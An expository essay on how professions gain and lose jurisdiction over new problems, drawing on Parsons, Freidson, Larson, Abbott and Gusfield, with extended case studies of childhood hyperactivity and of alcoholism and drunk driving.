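# How Professions Gain and Lose Authority over New Problems

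## Professions, jurisdiction and new problems

A profession is an occupation whose members apply abstract knowledge to particular cases and claim the right to control that work. Medicine and law are the usual examples. Sociologists call this right jurisdiction once other people recognise it, and it covers defining a kind of problem, explaining it and dealing with it. Most jurisdiction goes unnoticed because nobody disputes it, as with surgeons' right to treat broken legs. Disputes arise when several occupations can each claim a new problem, or familiar behaviour that people have begun to see as a new kind of problem.

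Restlessness in schoolchildren became a medical problem in the twentieth century. *Suffer the Restless Children* (Mayes and Rafalovich, 2006) begins its history in 1902, when the London pediatrician George Frederick Still described twenty children of normal intellect who could not sustain attention and did not respond to punishment. Still blamed a "defect of moral control" with a physical cause, which brought into medicine what had been a matter of character and upbringing. In 1937 Charles Bradley, who headed the staff of a children's home in Rhode Island, gave an amphetamine to thirty children to relieve headaches. It did not relieve them, but many of the children worked far better at school. Three researchers at the same home named "hyperkinetic impulse disorder" in 1957, and in 1961 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the stimulant Ritalin for children with behavioural problems.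 Objections began in June 1970, when the *Washington Post* reported that 5 to 10 percent of Omaha's schoolchildren were taking behaviour drugs (the figure was right only for pupils in special education). A House subcommittee held a hearing that September. In 1975 two journalists published a book calling the hyperactive child a myth, Benjamin Feingold blamed food additives, and the sociologist Peter Conrad argued in *The discovery of hyperkinesis* that physicians had turned deviant behaviour into a medical condition. The American Psychiatric Association added "attention deficit disorder" to its diagnostic manual in 1980, but the dispute over the drugs has continued.

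Mayes and Rafalovich point out that descriptions of the children hardly changed over those eighty years, while the explanations changed repeatedly. Each explanation brought its own remedy and put a different person in charge. A naughty child needs discipline from a parent or teacher, a child with a disordered brain needs a physician, and a child who reacts to food dyes needs a new diet. If the classroom is at fault, the child may need nothing. Whoever has the right to define the problem therefore largely decides what to do about it. How does an occupation gain that right?

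Medicine is too large a unit for answering this, because doctors disagreed about treatment. Laufer and Denhoff, two of the three who named the disorder, warned in 1957 that amphetamine was "no substitute for psychotherapy". By 1971 the psychiatrist Paul Wender wrote that psychotherapy for such children often came close to malpractice, because it kept a useful drug from them. In 1961 Rue Bucher and Anselm Strauss called groups within a profession "segments". Blok (2020), in *On Comparative Methodologies, or, How Professional Ecologies Vary*, describes a segment as a sub-group whose members share techniques and a sense of mission. A medical specialty is the clearest example. A segment can want a new problem for reasons that the rest of the profession does not share. By the 1970s fewer children were dying, pediatricians were spending much of their time supervising healthy ones, and nurse practitioners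 and family practitioners were competing for that work. Many pediatricians looked for a new mission in children's behaviour.

Sociologists have given three main accounts of how professions acquire authority. The accounts differ partly because each defines "profession" by a different central feature.

### Competence and trust: Parsons

Talcott Parsons, the leading American social theorist of the mid-twentieth century, began his analysis of the professions with what a society needs. In *The Professions and Social Structure* (1939), he held that many of the most important features of modern society depend on the smooth functioning of the professions. His main example was medicine, the subject of a chapter in *The Social System* (1951). Patients are ill, often frightened and unable to judge whether their treatment is any good, so an unscrupulous physician could easily exploit them. The norms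 of the physician's role protect patients by requiring physicians to judge each case by general standards, keep to matters of health and put the patient's welfare before their own profit. Parsons thought that doctors differed from businessmen in the institutions they worked under, not in how kind they were, and that these institutions gave patients a reason to trust doctors, but only within their field of competence.

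His encyclopedia article *Professions* (1968) sets out three criteria for a profession. Members must have formal training in an intellectual tradition, with some accepted way of validating that training. They must also have skill in using what they have learned. Finally, there must be institutional means of ensuring that they use that skill in socially responsible ways.

In Parsons's account, a profession takes on new problems when disciplined knowledge reaches a field that people had handled by rule of thumb. His best example is bacteriology. Pasteur and Koch made it possible to control infectious disease, Lister extended the work to surgery, and Americans who had studied in Europe brought the new science home to university medical schools. Physicians then worked out its clinical uses in teaching hospitals. It is hard to dispute that physicians gained authority over infection because they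 had learned something that worked and had institutions that could certify who knew it.

Parsons's account fits hyperactivity less well. Among the newer applied professions, he listed three partly developed fields based on psychology: therapy, education and social work. People in all three had good reason to take an interest in a child who could not sit still. His criteria help to judge whether each field has become a profession, but they do not settle which one should be responsible for the child. Physicians had not found a cause either. Laufer later admitted to "a nagging concern" that many of the children he and his colleagues diagnosed showed no clear sign of nervous system involvement.

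A follower of Parsons could reasonably reply that physicians were competent to treat the behaviour, whatever its cause. In 1963 Keith Conners and Leon Eisenberg published a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of Ritalin in 81 institutionalised children, and the treated children improved significantly. That is a reason to let physicians prescribe, but it does not settle whether restlessness in school was a medical matter. Many critics in the 1970s were arguing more about childhood and schooling than about pharmacology. Parsons saw the general difficulty, writing that the expert's position depends on how far people can neutralise the nontechnical concerns that bear on the work, and that this varies from field to field.

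### Monopoly and autonomy: Freidson and Larson

Eliot Freidson, whose *Profession of Medicine* appeared in 1970, saw autonomy as the mark of a profession, meaning freedom from outside control over its own work. He did not think competence and good conduct were enough to explain medicine's position. Plenty of occupations do skilled work and profess a spirit of service. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession*, an essay on his theory, raises the question of how anyone would measure a profession's devotion to service against a waiter's. Wolinsky, in *The Professional Dominance Perspective Revisited*, describes how an occupation wins autonomy in two stages. First it shows that its work is reliable and valuable, usually by setting educational requirements, adopting a code of ethics and forming an association. It can do most of this by itself. Then it has to persuade people with power,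 ultimately the state, to keep outsiders from interfering.

According to Freidson, an occupation trying to win independence claims that laypeople lack the knowledge to judge its work, that its members deserve trust without supervision, and that it will deal with its own incompetent or unethical members. Parsons had described much the same things as features of professions, but Freidson treated them as claims that may or may not be true.

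Physicians have autonomy and also direct the work of others in their field, which Freidson called professional dominance. The encyclopedia entry *Medical Personnel* traces much of this strength to a monopoly that the state grants through licensing, which affects who may admit patients to hospital, prescribe drugs and order laboratory tests. Magali Sarfatti Larson, in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), applied similar reasoning to professions generally. In what she called the "professional project", the leaders of an occupation try to convert scarce knowledge into income and standing by building a market that they control. Because buyers cannot inspect a professional service beforehand, these leaders standardise its providers through common training and then seek legal backing to keep everyone else out.

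On this view, a profession that already has power is well placed to acquire new problems. Physicians have final authority over what counts as illness, so they can apply the label to more of life, and Freidson observed that American medicine had taken over matters that people once understood in religious terms. He objected to only part of this expansion. He left technical questions, such as how a bacterium produces a disease, to experts, but he thought laypeople should have as much say as physicians on the moral question of whether a condition is undesirable. Physicians' existing power partly explains why restless children ended up with doctors instead of school counsellors. Once Ritalin became the favoured remedy, only a licensed prescriber could supply it.

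The historical record supports only part of this. Conrad emphasised drug companies' marketing, but according to Mayes and Rafalovich the companies would not finance research on psychiatric drugs for children, would not publicly recommend such drugs for them, and did not expect the market ever to be worth much. The National Institute of Mental Health, a federal body, funded the research instead, and in 1967 it made its first grant for studying stimulants in behaviourally disturbed children. Companies can promote a drug without paying for trials of it, so the two accounts do not directly contradict each other, but together they make it harder to believe that industry simply created the demand. The state also imposed restrictions as well as granting privileges. In 1971 federal authorities moved amphetamines and Ritalin into a stricter legal class, which tightened the rules on prescribing and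 capped production.

Freidson and Larson also leave a more general gap, because they mostly follow one occupation as it deals with the state, its market and its subordinates. Physicians held licences long before they began treating inattentive children in any number, so their monopoly cannot by itself explain why they took up the problem when they did. It also does little to explain which physicians take up the problem, since pediatricians and psychiatrists hold the same licence.

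### Contests over work: Abbott

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott, who had earlier studied the emergence of psychiatry, proposed that historians study a piece of work and the groups that compete for it, rather than follow one profession from its first association to its licensing law. Blok quotes his call for the history of professions to begin with "case studies of jurisdictions and jurisdictional disputes". Abbott reasoned that professions depend on one another because jurisdiction is more or less exclusive, so what one group gains limits what the others can hold. Psychotherapists, for example, took over people's personal troubles from the clergy. A new technology, or the weakening of an established group, can therefore set off moves by professions that had no part in the original change. Some contests end with one group in full control and others in some division of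 the work.

Abbott's approach broke with Parsons's. According to the textbook chapter *Neo-functionalism*, the older theory needed each profession to be distinct so that all of them could fit together like a jigsaw, whereas Abbott was interested in what happens where they overlap.

Abbott also argued that professions compete through abstract knowledge, by which he meant general knowledge that is not tied to particular tasks. In a passage reproduced in *The professions as an object of study*, he remarked that beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can adopt codes of ethics, but only a body of abstract knowledge allows a group to redefine its problems, defend them against rivals and seize new ones. His examples of problems that medicine had recently seized include hyperactivity in children, alcoholism and obesity. A teacher's complaint about a boy who would not stay in his chair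 concerned that boy and that classroom, but the diagnosis "hyperkinetic impulse disorder" connected him with children elsewhere, with a theory about the part of the brain that filters incoming stimuli, and with a drug that might act on it. Abbott divided professional work of this sort into diagnosis (classifying a case), inference (reasoning about it when the answer is not obvious) and treatment (acting on it).

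Abbott's theory of how professions develop risks being circular. The book review *The system of professions* quotes him as writing that the theory "creates my definition of professions". If a profession is defined as an occupation that uses abstract knowledge to take over new work, then finding that professions do this is not a discovery. The theory has empirical content only if an observer can judge how useful a group's abstractions are before the contest for the work is over.

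Abbott's account is especially useful for new problems because it deals with timing. It directs attention to work that no group securely controls and to groups that have lost some of their own work. Pediatricians in the 1970s fit that description closely, since they faced competition from nurse practitioners and had too little serious illness to treat. Blok and his colleagues in Denmark have applied the approach to work that is still taking shape, which they call "proto-jurisdictions". In one of their cases, managing water as the climate changes, engineers and landscape architects depend on each other more or less as equals. In another, preventing lifestyle diseases, nurses remain largely subordinate to doctors.

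The theory is much weaker at predicting who will win. According to the same review, it has many variables but no way of weighting them, so it can predict where a contest will break out but not how it will end. Abbott also treats the contestants as professions and laypeople mostly as an audience the professions have to convince. But laypeople were more active in the hyperactivity case. Parents who accepted Feingold's theory formed associations in virtually every state, and Conrad thought that lobbying by the Association for Children with Learning Disabilities had helped spread the medical view. Gil Eyal's later idea of a network of expertise, which includes everyone and everything that makes a task possible, gives laypeople a larger role.

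### Credentials, ability and recognition

All three accounts touch on the distinction between credentials, ability and recognition, which everyday talk about "experts" tends to blur. A credential certifies that someone has completed a course of training or passed a test. Ability is being able to do the task. Recognition is other people's acceptance that a particular person or group should do it, and jurisdiction consists of recognition. *The professions as an object of study* includes among its borderline cases skilled pickpockets, who can develop great ability without credentials or recognition. A licensed beautician has a credential and usually the ability to match, but people don't turn to beauticians to diagnose a skin disease.

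The people around the hyperactive child had these things in different proportions. In the 1963 trial, parents and child-care workers, not physicians, rated the children's symptoms, so the evidence for the drug rested on what people without medical training could observe. Eric Denhoff, another of the three who had named the disorder, complained in 1971 that prescriptions had come to depend mostly on a teacher's or parent's description of the child. He wrote that physicians made little use of the further information needed to tell the disorder from other conditions that make children overactive. Teachers and parents were in effect doing much of the identifying, with no credential for it, while some physicians signed the prescriptions without doing the part of the work they were trained for.

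Ability and recognition could even move in opposite directions. Many clinicians had taken a child's improvement on stimulants as confirmation of the diagnosis. In 1978 Judith Rapoport and her colleagues at the National Institute of Mental Health reported that ordinary children improved similarly, so this test could not identify the children who had the disorder. Two years later the American Psychiatric Association published its official category for the disorder. Psychiatrists could fairly say that explicit criteria were the remedy for the weakness Rapoport had exposed, and work on them was already under way when her results came out. But psychiatrists wrote the criteria, and by then few people with power over the matter expected teachers or parents to do it.

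## How a profession makes a new problem its own

More groups have claimed authority over heavy drinking than over restlessness in children. In Britain and the United States, clergy have treated it as a sin, magistrates as an offence, physicians as a disease and road-safety officials as a cause of crashes. None of these groups has completely displaced the others, so a man who hits a parked car after drinking heavily may still hear from a judge, a doctor and his pastor.

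In Abbott's account, a group takes over a problem in roughly three steps. Work becomes open to claim, the group redescribes the problem in its own terms, and it defends the new description with general knowledge that may later help it claim other work. Drinking illustrates the process well because some claims succeeded and others failed, and one of the most successful came from people who were not acting as members of any profession.

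### How work becomes open to claim

In the fourth chapter of *The System of Professions*, Abbott discussed "disturbances", the events that unsettle an existing division of work. Many begin outside the professions, when a new technology or a new kind of organisation creates new tasks or makes old ones pointless. According to the book review *The system of professions*, microfilm and then computers threatened librarians' established work, while schools gave them the new post of school librarian. Other disturbances begin among the professions themselves. One group may develop a new technique, and another may abandon a task or do it so badly that rivals see a chance to take it over. Disturbances also spread, since a profession that moves into attractive new work often neglects its old work, which another group then takes over.

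The car was a technological disturbance. Drunk people had mostly been a danger to themselves when they travelled on foot, but they could easily kill strangers when they drove. Police, engineers and insurers now had a reason to care about drinking that was unrelated to the drinker's morals or health.

From the 1860s, a small group of American physicians ran asylums for drunkards, while Protestant churches and temperance societies campaigned against alcohol itself. The campaigners won Prohibition, a national ban on making and selling alcoholic drinks, which took effect in 1920. Most of the asylums closed around that time, partly because people expected drunkards to disappear along with drink. When the ban ended in 1933, there were still plenty of heavy drinkers, but the temperance leaders had lost much of their standing as authorities on the subject and few physicians still specialised in it.

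Physicians were slow to fill the gap, and many general hospitals turned drunkards away. In 1935 two men trying to stay sober, the stockbroker Bill Wilson and the surgeon Bob Smith, founded Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), a fellowship in which alcoholics help one another abstain. Researchers at Yale University began a programme of alcohol studies a few years later.

### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

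A group that wants to take on a problem has to show that it can, in Abbott's terms, diagnose it, reason about it and treat it. Jutel (2021), in *Uncertainty and the inconvenient facts of diagnosis*, argues that if a profession's claim depends on these abilities, a patient whom nobody can diagnose is a serious difficulty for medicine, which defines itself by its diagnoses.

Diagnosis has two steps. The professional assembles a picture of the case, using rules about which facts matter, and then finds the category that fits it. Suppose police find a man lying drunk on a pavement on a Saturday night. A minister would ask about his conscience, his family and his broken promises to stop drinking. A magistrate would ask where he lay, whether he was disorderly and how often he had been in court before. A physician would ask whether his hands shake in the morning, how much he can drink before he shows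 it and what state his liver is in. If he had been on his way to his car, a traffic officer would care mostly about the concentration of alcohol in his blood. Each ignores most of the facts the others collect, so they have very different pictures of the man when they choose a category.

Physicians had medical categories for drinking early on. Day and Morris trace the idea that habitual drunkenness is "a disease of the mind" to Benjamin Rush in America and to Thomas Trotter, a ship's surgeon who set out his view in an 1804 essay. Trotter granted that priests and moralists meant well but complained that they had forgotten the physical force of habit. In 1849 the Swedish physician Magnus Huss introduced the word "alcoholism" for the damage that long drinking does to the body and mind. Members of AA later used the word for an inability to stop after the first drink. That is a different condition,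 since a person can ruin his liver by drinking and still be able to stop after one drink.

Inference is the reasoning a professional does when the diagnosis does not dictate the treatment. A physician can often reason by elimination, trying one remedy and learning from its failure. Abbott describes this sort of reasoning when he remarks that treatment may mean "a combination of treatments conditional on prior results" (quoted in Carrigan 2023, in a discussion of academic work). A barrister has only one trial, so he has to plan the whole case beforehand. In both jobs the client pays for judgement that he could not get from a manual.

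Abbott thought that a profession's claim was weak when this reasoning became routine, because other people could then do the work for less. The review of his book gives the example of library cataloguing, an esoteric skill until librarians codified it so thoroughly that clerical staff took it over. Diagnosing drunken drivers in Britain became routine in a similar way. Before 1967, a police doctor commonly examined the suspect and gave an opinion on whether drink had made him unfit to drive. The Road Safety Act of that year set a legal limit for alcohol in the blood and let constables give a preliminary breath test at the roadside. A doctor still took the blood sample, but the main question no longer required a doctor's judgement.

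A profession's claim to a problem is also weak at the opposite extreme, where every case calls for unlimited inference. Outsiders then cannot tell skill from guesswork, and the profession has trouble training newcomers or explaining why two of its members disagree. Psychoanalysts who treated drinking as a symptom of buried conflict had roughly this problem. They had to look for the conflict afresh in each patient, and if treatment failed, it might only mean that they had not looked long enough.

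Not everyone accepts that heavy uncertainty counts against a profession. In *What Are the Issues of Focusing on Irreducible Uncertainties in Professional Work?*, Champy uses a discussion of Abbott's book to bring out "prudential professionalism", the kind needed where no amount of knowledge will remove the uncertainty. Some work may be like that, but Abbott was concerned with what a group can defend before outsiders, and work that requires judgement in every case can still be hard to defend. The two positions are therefore compatible unless one assumes that society gives jurisdiction to whoever deserves it.

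Alcoholics Anonymous is an awkward case because its reasoning was very routine. Members were told not to take the first drink that day, and to call another member when tempted. Anyone could learn this in an evening, which helped the fellowship spread and made its method nearly impossible for a profession to monopolise.

Treatment brings the professional's conclusion back to the client, and Abbott's concern here was with results. If results are poor and outsiders can easily measure them, everyone can see the failure and a rival with something better can prove it. A profession whose results cannot be measured at all is unable to show that it does any good, and rivals can promise just as much. The courts' results with drunkenness were poor and easy to measure. American police made about two million arrests for public drunkenness in 1965, around a third of all arrests, and many of the men had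 been locked up before. A minister who promised to save the drinker's soul had no way to measure his results. Some drinkers became sober after a conversion, but a minister could hardly show how the soul of a man who relapsed would have fared without him.

Physicians chose a goal, sobriety, that others could check. In 1977 Griffith Edwards and colleagues in London published a trial of 100 men with drinking problems. Half received a single session of advice, in which they were told that the solution lay in their own hands. The other half were offered months of psychiatric care, medication, an introduction to AA and, if they needed it, a hospital bed. After a year there was no significant difference in outcome between the groups. The men were all married and had all gone through a long assessment, so the result may not hold for homeless drinkers or for those with severe withdrawal symptoms.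 It was still the sort of result that Abbott thought dangerous to a profession, because it measured how little specialist care had added.

Professions can protect themselves partly by deciding which parts of the treatment to keep. Carrigan points out that a profession strengthens its exclusiveness when it defines the tasks its own members need not perform, because its members are left with the work that requires judgement. American alcohol clinics came to work somewhat like this from the 1950s onwards. Physicians managed withdrawal and signed admissions, while counsellors, many of them recovering alcoholics without degrees, ran the groups that filled most of the patient's day. But it is less clear than usual which side was delegating, because the counsellors had brought their method from AA rather than learning it from the physicians.

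### Abstraction and the arguments for taking over work

Mechanics also diagnose, reason and repair, but in Abbott's view they lack the abstract knowledge that helps professions take over new kinds of problems. A concept can be abstract because it leaves out detail and so covers many cases, or because it belongs to a worked-out formal system, as a disease does when physicians define it by its cause. Either kind of abstraction helps a group move into new work, but a concept can leave out too much detail. "Maladjustment", for example, covers the drinker, the truant and the unhappy wife, but it gives no particular group a reason to treat them. Abbott thought the most useful degree of abstraction depended on the competition a profession faced.

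He described several arguments by which a group uses abstract knowledge to take over work, under the heading "The Mechanisms of Jurisdiction Shift". The most direct is reduction, in which a group claims that the new problem is a case of one it already handles. Trotter's essay is a clear example. If habitual drunkenness is a disease, the drunkard is a patient like any other, and physicians need no separate argument for treating him. Lawyers can do the same by claiming that a family quarrel is a dispute over rights.

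Metaphor is a looser way to claim a problem. The profession argues only that the new problem is enough like an old one for the same reasoning to work. In 2000 Thomas McLellan and colleagues argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that dependence on alcohol and other drugs resembles type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and asthma. Patients with these conditions often fail to follow their treatment, and many relapse. People don't conclude that insulin is useless when a diabetic relapses, and McLellan and his colleagues thought that insurers and physicians should judge addiction treatment by the same standard. The comparison doesn't show what addiction is, but it changes what counts as failure, which is a considerable advantage for a treatment whose disappointing results are easy to see.

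A group can also start from its remedy and look for other problems it might help. Doctors in the 1980s used naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids, to treat heroin addiction. In 1992 two groups of American researchers reported that it also reduced relapse among alcoholics, and regulators approved it for that use in 1994. Such an extension gives the prescriber a place in the new work even if nobody agrees on what causes the problem. Laypeople can extend a remedy too. By 1960, addicts had adapted AA's twelve steps for narcotics, gamblers for gambling and overeaters for food, without the backing of a profession. Extending a treatment therefore seems to need less abstract theory than the other arguments do.

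The argument from mild cases has probably brought medicine the largest number of potential patients. A group that already controls a serious condition argues that some milder trouble, which other people have been handling, is its early stage. Abbott's long case study is about ordinary personal problems in the United States. In the mid-nineteenth century, people took these problems to their minister, if to anyone, while psychiatrists ran asylums for the insane. Early in the twentieth century, psychiatrists began to argue that everyday nervousness and unhappiness could lead to insanity, and that treating them would prevent it. Abbott describes the outcome as a surrender by the clergy.

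E. M. Jellinek, the best-known of the Yale researchers, supplied an argument of this kind for drinking. He described alcoholism as a progression in which a person who drinks for relief begins to have blackouts, which he took as the start of an early phase, then loses control over how much he drinks, and eventually stays drunk for days. Under this scheme, someone who occasionally forgets part of an evening is already in the early phase. Jellinek based his first version, in 1946, on a questionnaire that AA had designed and printed in its own magazine. He used 98 replies, all from men whose drinking had become bad enough to bring them to AA. The sample left out people who had blackouts in their twenties and then settled down, so Jellinek could not tell from it how often the early signs lead to the later ones.

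In 2005 Deborah Dawson and colleagues reported survey results for 4,422 American adults who had previously met the criteria for alcohol dependence. Only a quarter of them still met those criteria in the year before the survey, and only about a quarter had ever had any treatment. Such interviews miss people who have died, and they depend on memory. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a disease that usually gets worse unless somebody intervenes. The American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual nonetheless put all problem drinkers on one scale. A person who meets two of its eleven criteria within a year has a mild "alcohol use disorder", and a person who meets six or more has a severe one. The single scale puts both mild and severe cases within psychiatry's jurisdiction, without committing psychiatrists to the view that mild cases become severe.

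### Owning a problem, explaining it and having to fix it

Abbott usually treated defining a problem, explaining it and acting on it as parts of one claim. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield separated them in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of drinking and driving. He wrote that a group owns a public problem if it can influence how the public defines it. Causal responsibility is a matter of belief about what caused the problem, and political responsibility is the obligation to do something about it. One group may have all three, but often the owner of a problem blames a second group and expects a third to fix it.

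The temperance churches owned the problem of drink before 1920. They blamed alcohol and the saloon, and they wanted the government to act. After 1933 AA and the Yale researchers had more influence on the public definition of the problem, and they located the cause in a minority of people who could not drink safely. Brewers and distillers could easily accept this explanation because it implied that their product was harmless to everyone else. The obligation to act fell mostly on the alcoholic and those who helped him. The problem could have changed in these ways even if the number of heavy drinkers had stayed the same.

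In his study of drunken driving, Gusfield argued that officials and researchers had written a "drama of individualism", with the "killer drunk" as its villain. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later appreciation of the book, summarises his argument that this view of crashes came from political and ethical choices, not from "objective" conditions. It blamed crashes on the motorist's moral failings and left out social institutions and the physical surroundings. A town with no late buses, and with bars beside its main roads, also makes drunken driving likely, and car makers could build vehicles in which people survived a collision. William Haddon, the physician who became the first head of the federal highway safety agency in 1966, analysed crashes as sudden transfers of energy to the human body, much as an epidemiologist might trace an infection. This led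 him to consider padded dashboards and seat belts equally with drivers' sobriety.

The evidence shows that alcohol matters in crashes, though Gusfield's argument can sound as though it did not matter much. The encyclopedia entry *Drinking and Driving* puts the risk of a crash at a blood alcohol level of .05 percent at double that of a sober driver, and at .08 at ten times as high. At .15 and above, where most arrested drivers are, it is hundreds of times as high. The entry notes that a taste for risk may lead the same people both to drink and to crash, but it reports near-universal agreement that alcohol is a direct cause. Part of Gusfield's point still holds, because a crash that has several causes can be prevented at several points. Deciding whether to put the effort into police patrols, late buses or safer cars also requires judging the costs and whom it is fair to burden.

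Ownership of drunken driving soon moved again. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunken driver killed her daughter, and within a few years the organisation had helped to change many state and federal laws. Its members had no theory of alcohol or accidents that the traffic experts lacked. They spoke as relatives of the dead, and they persuaded the public to regard the driver as a criminal and legislators that they had to act. Police, courts and clinics still did nearly all the work with drivers. This arrangement is easy to describe in Gusfield's terms but harder to place in Abbott's, because the group with the most influence over the definition of the problem was not a profession and did not want to do the work.

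### Does abstraction win contests?

If groups win control of new problems through abstract knowledge, a group should have a useful theory before it gains control, and the group with the better theory should usually win. But a group may instead win for other reasons and then have the money, journals and university posts to develop a theory that makes its victory look deserved.

The history of drinking gives some support to both. Rush and Trotter had the disease theory by 1804, long before physicians had much control over drunkards, so medicine can't have invented it to justify a jurisdiction it already held. But the theory alone did not win physicians that jurisdiction. For more than a century, preachers and police continued to deal with drunkards too, and when a great opportunity came in 1933, physicians largely let it pass. Large numbers of them began treating alcoholics only after AA had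 made recovery visible and lay campaigners had spent years telling the public that the alcoholic was a sick person who could be helped. In 1956 the American Medical Association urged general hospitals to admit alcoholics as patients.

Fuller theories came later. Jellinek's *The Disease Concept of Alcoholism* (1960) distinguished five types of alcoholism and considered only two of them diseases in the strict sense. Jellinek also wrote that "a disease is what the medical profession recognizes as such". This sounds cynical, but it is a fair description of how medical categories work, since no fact about the liver or the brain decides where illness begins. If Jellinek was right, physicians made alcoholism a disease by recognising it as one, and his theory described what they had already recognised. In 1970 Congress created a national institute for research on alcohol, and over the following decades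 its grants paid for much of the research on genes and brain chemistry that physicians now cite when they call alcoholism a disease.

It also matters whether the theory had to be right. A central claim of AA and of Jellinek was that an alcoholic who takes one drink loses control over the next. Alan Marlatt and colleagues tested this in 1973 with 32 alcoholic men and 32 social drinkers, who believed they were comparing the taste of different drinks. Some of the men received tonic water and others vodka and tonic, and the researchers told half of each group the truth and misled the other half. Both the alcoholics and the social drinkers drank more if they believed their drink contained vodka, while its actual presence made no significant difference. A short laboratory session is very different from drinking at home, and the experiment does not show that alcoholics can drink safely, but it suggests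 that the alcohol itself did not trigger the loss of control in the way the theory required. Physicians still kept their place in the treatment of alcoholism. A theory that only justified authority they had already won could easily survive such a result, but so could one that had helped them win it, if it could lose a single claim without collapsing.

Abbott has a good defence against part of this evidence. He said that abstraction distinguishes professions from other occupations when they compete, which is a narrower claim than saying that the most abstract group wins. AA's success does not refute him, because AA was not competing for a jurisdiction in his sense. Its rules commit it to remaining "forever nonprofessional", and it never tried to stop anyone else from treating drinkers. But this defence leaves the theory unable to explain much about how medicine got its opportunity, and in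 this case laypeople provided a large part of it.

Contests in which both sides have abstract knowledge are a better test, and law and medicine both have a great deal of it. The criminologist Nils Christie, in *Law and Medicine*, described a continuous battle between the two over which of them drinkers, delinquents and drug abusers belong to, with "imperialists" in each camp who wanted more scope for their own approach. Lawyers had a developed theory of guilt and responsibility, physicians had a theory of disease, and neither was obviously more abstract. Since the 1960s medicine has gained ground over public drunkenness, while the law has kept firm control of drunk driving. The drinking may be the same in both cases, and each profession has the same theories available. The main difference is that the driver endangers other people, which makes the public much less willing to see him as a patient.

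*Doctors and Drunks* (Freed, 2008) examined a competition within medicine, between addiction medicine and addiction psychiatry, to "own" the medical treatment of addiction. Addiction medicine dates from 1954 and grew quickly between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it attracted many doctors who were recovering from alcoholism or drug abuse and were loyal to AA. Both groups regarded addiction as a disease. That idea could help physicians as a whole against the courts and the churches, but it gave a hospital no reason to put one group in charge rather than the other. Psychiatrists could cite their training in mental disorders, and many addiction medicine doctors could cite their own experience as patients.

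## Where claims are made and how they are settled

In the third chapter of *The System of Professions*, Abbott distinguished three audiences that a profession has to convince: the legal system, public opinion and the workplace. Convincing each one takes different kinds of evidence, and their views change at different speeds. A hospital that puts addiction psychiatrists rather than addiction medicine doctors in charge of a ward settles a claim to jurisdiction only for that ward. Legislators could decide differently for a whole country, and patients could ignore both decisions.

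### Law, public opinion and the workplace

In the legal arena, a profession asks legislators, courts or officials for exclusive rights to a title, an activity or the fees for it. The claim has to be precise, because a court can punish unlicensed practitioners only if a statute defines what they may not do. The profession tells lawmakers about its examinations, its code of conduct and the harm that unqualified people have caused. The rights that lawmakers grant usually last. In 1804, English solicitors gained a monopoly on preparing property transfers for payment, and they kept it until the 1980s, when Parliament admitted licensed conveyancers.

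The claims a profession makes to the public are vaguer. It wants people to see a problem as the kind it handles and to bring that problem to its members. Visible successes help, and so do the stock characters in newspapers and films. The public tends to imagine "the lawyer" as one sort of person, although a country solicitor and a corporate lawyer do mostly different work. Abbott thought such images change over decades.

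In the workplace, claims are about who does which tasks. A person who can do a task and is there when others are not, such as overnight, has a strong claim to it, even if their licence doesn't cover it. These arrangements can change within months, when staff leave or a manager buys new equipment.

English law offices show how far the arenas can diverge. Abbott's earlier article *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) cites an estimate that about 75,000 managing clerks worked for solicitors in 1939, or roughly five for every solicitor. A later estimate, for the 1960s, was only 30,000. The law reserved the preparation of deeds to qualified people, but an experienced clerk could draft one as well as his employer and probably better than a newly qualified solicitor. Abbott attributes this kind of blurring to subordinates picking up a working version of a profession's knowledge on the job. A busy office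 sorts people by ability, even though the law treats all solicitors as competent and all clerks as incompetent. Nobody had much reason to complain, since the client got a valid deed, the clerk had a job, and the solicitor signed the document and collected the fee.

The monopoly still determined who could own the business and who answered for mistakes, but it controlled the clerks' daily work much less than the statute suggested.

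Between 1937 and 1944, the American lawyers' national association tried to settle the boundaries of lawyers' work by reaching agreements with collection agencies, insurance agents, trust companies, estate agents and accountants, among others. Practitioners in the other occupations had ignored earlier state-level agreements, so lawyers in New York and Pennsylvania had to keep renegotiating with the bankers. Abbott judged that the national agreements "had little to do with workplace reality".

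A profession can also lose work without any visible contest. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the solicitors' association, complained that London merchants, tired of the delay and expense of the High Court, were taking their disputes to private arbitrators. He said such an arbitrator "knows about as much of law as he does of theology". Abbott found little sign of a serious attack on the arbitrators. The lawyers still had their monopoly over the courts, but many clients had left. Abbott's evidence for the article was mostly lawyers' complaints about unqualified competitors, which are likely to miss losses of this kind.

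### Kinds of settlement

Contests over work seldom end with one side taking everything. Abbott listed several other arrangements, each of which leaves the weaker group with something.

| Settlement | How the groups share the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | One profession defines the problem, explains it and deals with it | Surgeons remove inflamed appendixes |
| Subordination | One profession directs the work of another | A radiographer takes an X-ray that a physician has ordered |
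| Division of labour | Groups of similar standing each do a separate part | An architect plans a building and a structural engineer calculates its loads |
| Control of the theory only | One profession supplies the concepts, while others also do the work | Psychiatrists supplied much of the theory of psychotherapy that American social workers practised |
| Advisory rights | One profession may comment on work that another controls | A psychiatrist reports on whether a defendant is fit for trial, and the judge decides |
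| Division by type of client | Groups do similar work for different people | A wealthy couple takes its troubles to a psychiatrist and a poor one to a social worker |

The same work can be settled differently in different arenas. English solicitors had full control of property transfers in law, but in the office subordinates did much of the work. Some settlements are also less stable than others. When a profession controls only the theory, other people become skilled at the practice and may eventually write their own theory. Advisory rights can be the remains of a jurisdiction a group has lost or the beginning of one it hopes to gain, and it is often hard to tell which at the time.

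### Boundary work

Every settlement needs a boundary between one group's work and another's, and much of the public contest consists of describing that boundary. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this boundary work. Philosophers had long looked for the feature that separates science from everything else. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) instead examines how scientists themselves draw the line when they want money, authority or freedom from interference. They choose which characteristics to attribute to science according to whom they want to exclude.

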